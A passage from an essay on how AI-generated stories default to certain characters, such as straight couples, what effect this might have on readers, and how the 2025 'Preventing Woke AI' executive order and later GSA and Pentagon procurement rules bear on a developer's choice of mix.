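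Any effect on opportunity is likely to be small for each reader, because the effects along a causal chain multiply. In an invented example, a year of generated stories lowers some students' confidence by 0.1 standard deviations, and each full standard deviation of lost confidence lowers exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations. Scores then fall by 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 standard deviations, which no student or teacher would notice. But if half of these students would otherwise have passed, about 49.2% now pass, or about 8,000 fewer per million such students.

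An experiment would need about 78,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. The replications of stereotype threat were far too small to detect it, so they don't rule out an effect that would matter across a whole country. But they are no evidence for one either, and the true effect could as easily be zero.

### Mirrors, requests and institutions

Language models often reproduce patterns in existing fiction, which may be what readers want. GPT-3's topics for men and women, for example, closely matched those in published books. Repeating a norm can help sustain it without making it worse. But the similarity to existing fiction weakens the claim that generated stories cause inequality to persist. If a reader would otherwise have picked up a novel with the same straight white couple, the generated story has changed nothing. It matters more when it replaces something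 different, such as when a Norwegian child reads it instead of a Norwegian book.

User demand explains less of the default than it might seem to, because a model can turn a majority preference into a much stronger default. Suppose that 93% of the people who ask for a love story want a man and a woman, and 7% want a same-sex couple. A model that always writes the more popular kind would satisfy 93% of these users but never write a same-sex couple.

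Users can ask for other characters in a chat, but they have to notice the default first, and naming an identity often changes the plot as well as the cast. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people who write with autocomplete can't give the model such instructions, although in their tests GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text contained Indian details. A user who types enough of the name will get Shah Rukh Khan, the Indian film star, instead of Sylvester Stallone. Pupils who read a generated story on a worksheet can't ask for other characters.

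The objection about institutions is the most serious challenge to reducing inequality by editing stories. Rewriting a story to make Maria the star student doesn't give her school a maths teacher. Kerche and colleagues largely agree, since they want research to go beyond "fixing" data and confront the power relations behind it. In a University of Kentucky release, Zook adds that studies like theirs can expose bias but won't erase it, and asks companies to be clearer about their data and design.

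A follower of Gramsci would reply that the objection separates stories from institutions too sharply, because a chatbot that a school uses for teaching is part of the school. This is a fair point about where to look for effects, but it doesn't show that the effects are large. Better stories are compatible with better-funded schools, but the risk is that a company or a ministry will offer better stories, which are cheap, instead of better funding.

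### Who chooses the mix

If a company does change its stories, it has to decide how many characters of each kind to write, and no baseline for that decision is neutral. President Trump intervened in this dispute on 23 July 2025 by signing an executive order that restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology. Its examples of DEI in AI include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and concepts such as intersectionality and "transgenderism". It cites an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers.

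The order requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. The truthfulness principle doesn't cover a love story, because there is no fact about whom an invented nurse marries. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" in the order favours existing defaults. It applies when a developer adjusts a model so that 7% of couples are same-sex, but not when a model writes only straight couples because of its training text. An official could call that adjustment a manipulation of "sexual representation", although the phrase may refer only to the balance of men and women. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a briefing on the order, calls its implications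 for Black communities "deeply concerning".

The order applies only to federal purchases and states that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market. It could still affect ordinary users if companies sell one model to everybody and design it for their strictest customer.

Its wording has had mixed success since then. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause that included the "unbiased AI principles". In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, including some to these principles.

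The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the GSA removed most references to the principles and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to ensure their models answer factual questions accurately. The government may still test a model for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.

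The Pentagon followed the order more closely. In a 20 October memo, it gave its buyers contract templates they could adapt to enforce the principles and reminded them that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

Tests for "unsolicited ideological content" would be hard to apply to fiction, because one official might object to a lesbian couple in a story whose prompt didn't mention sexuality, while another might see more ideology in fifty straight couples in a row. A developer that leaves the training text's proportions unchanged is also making a political choice.

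The order does, however, allow vendors to disclose ideological judgments through a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If a company published both the mix of couples it intends and the mix its model actually writes, it could arguably correct the default and still comply with the order.
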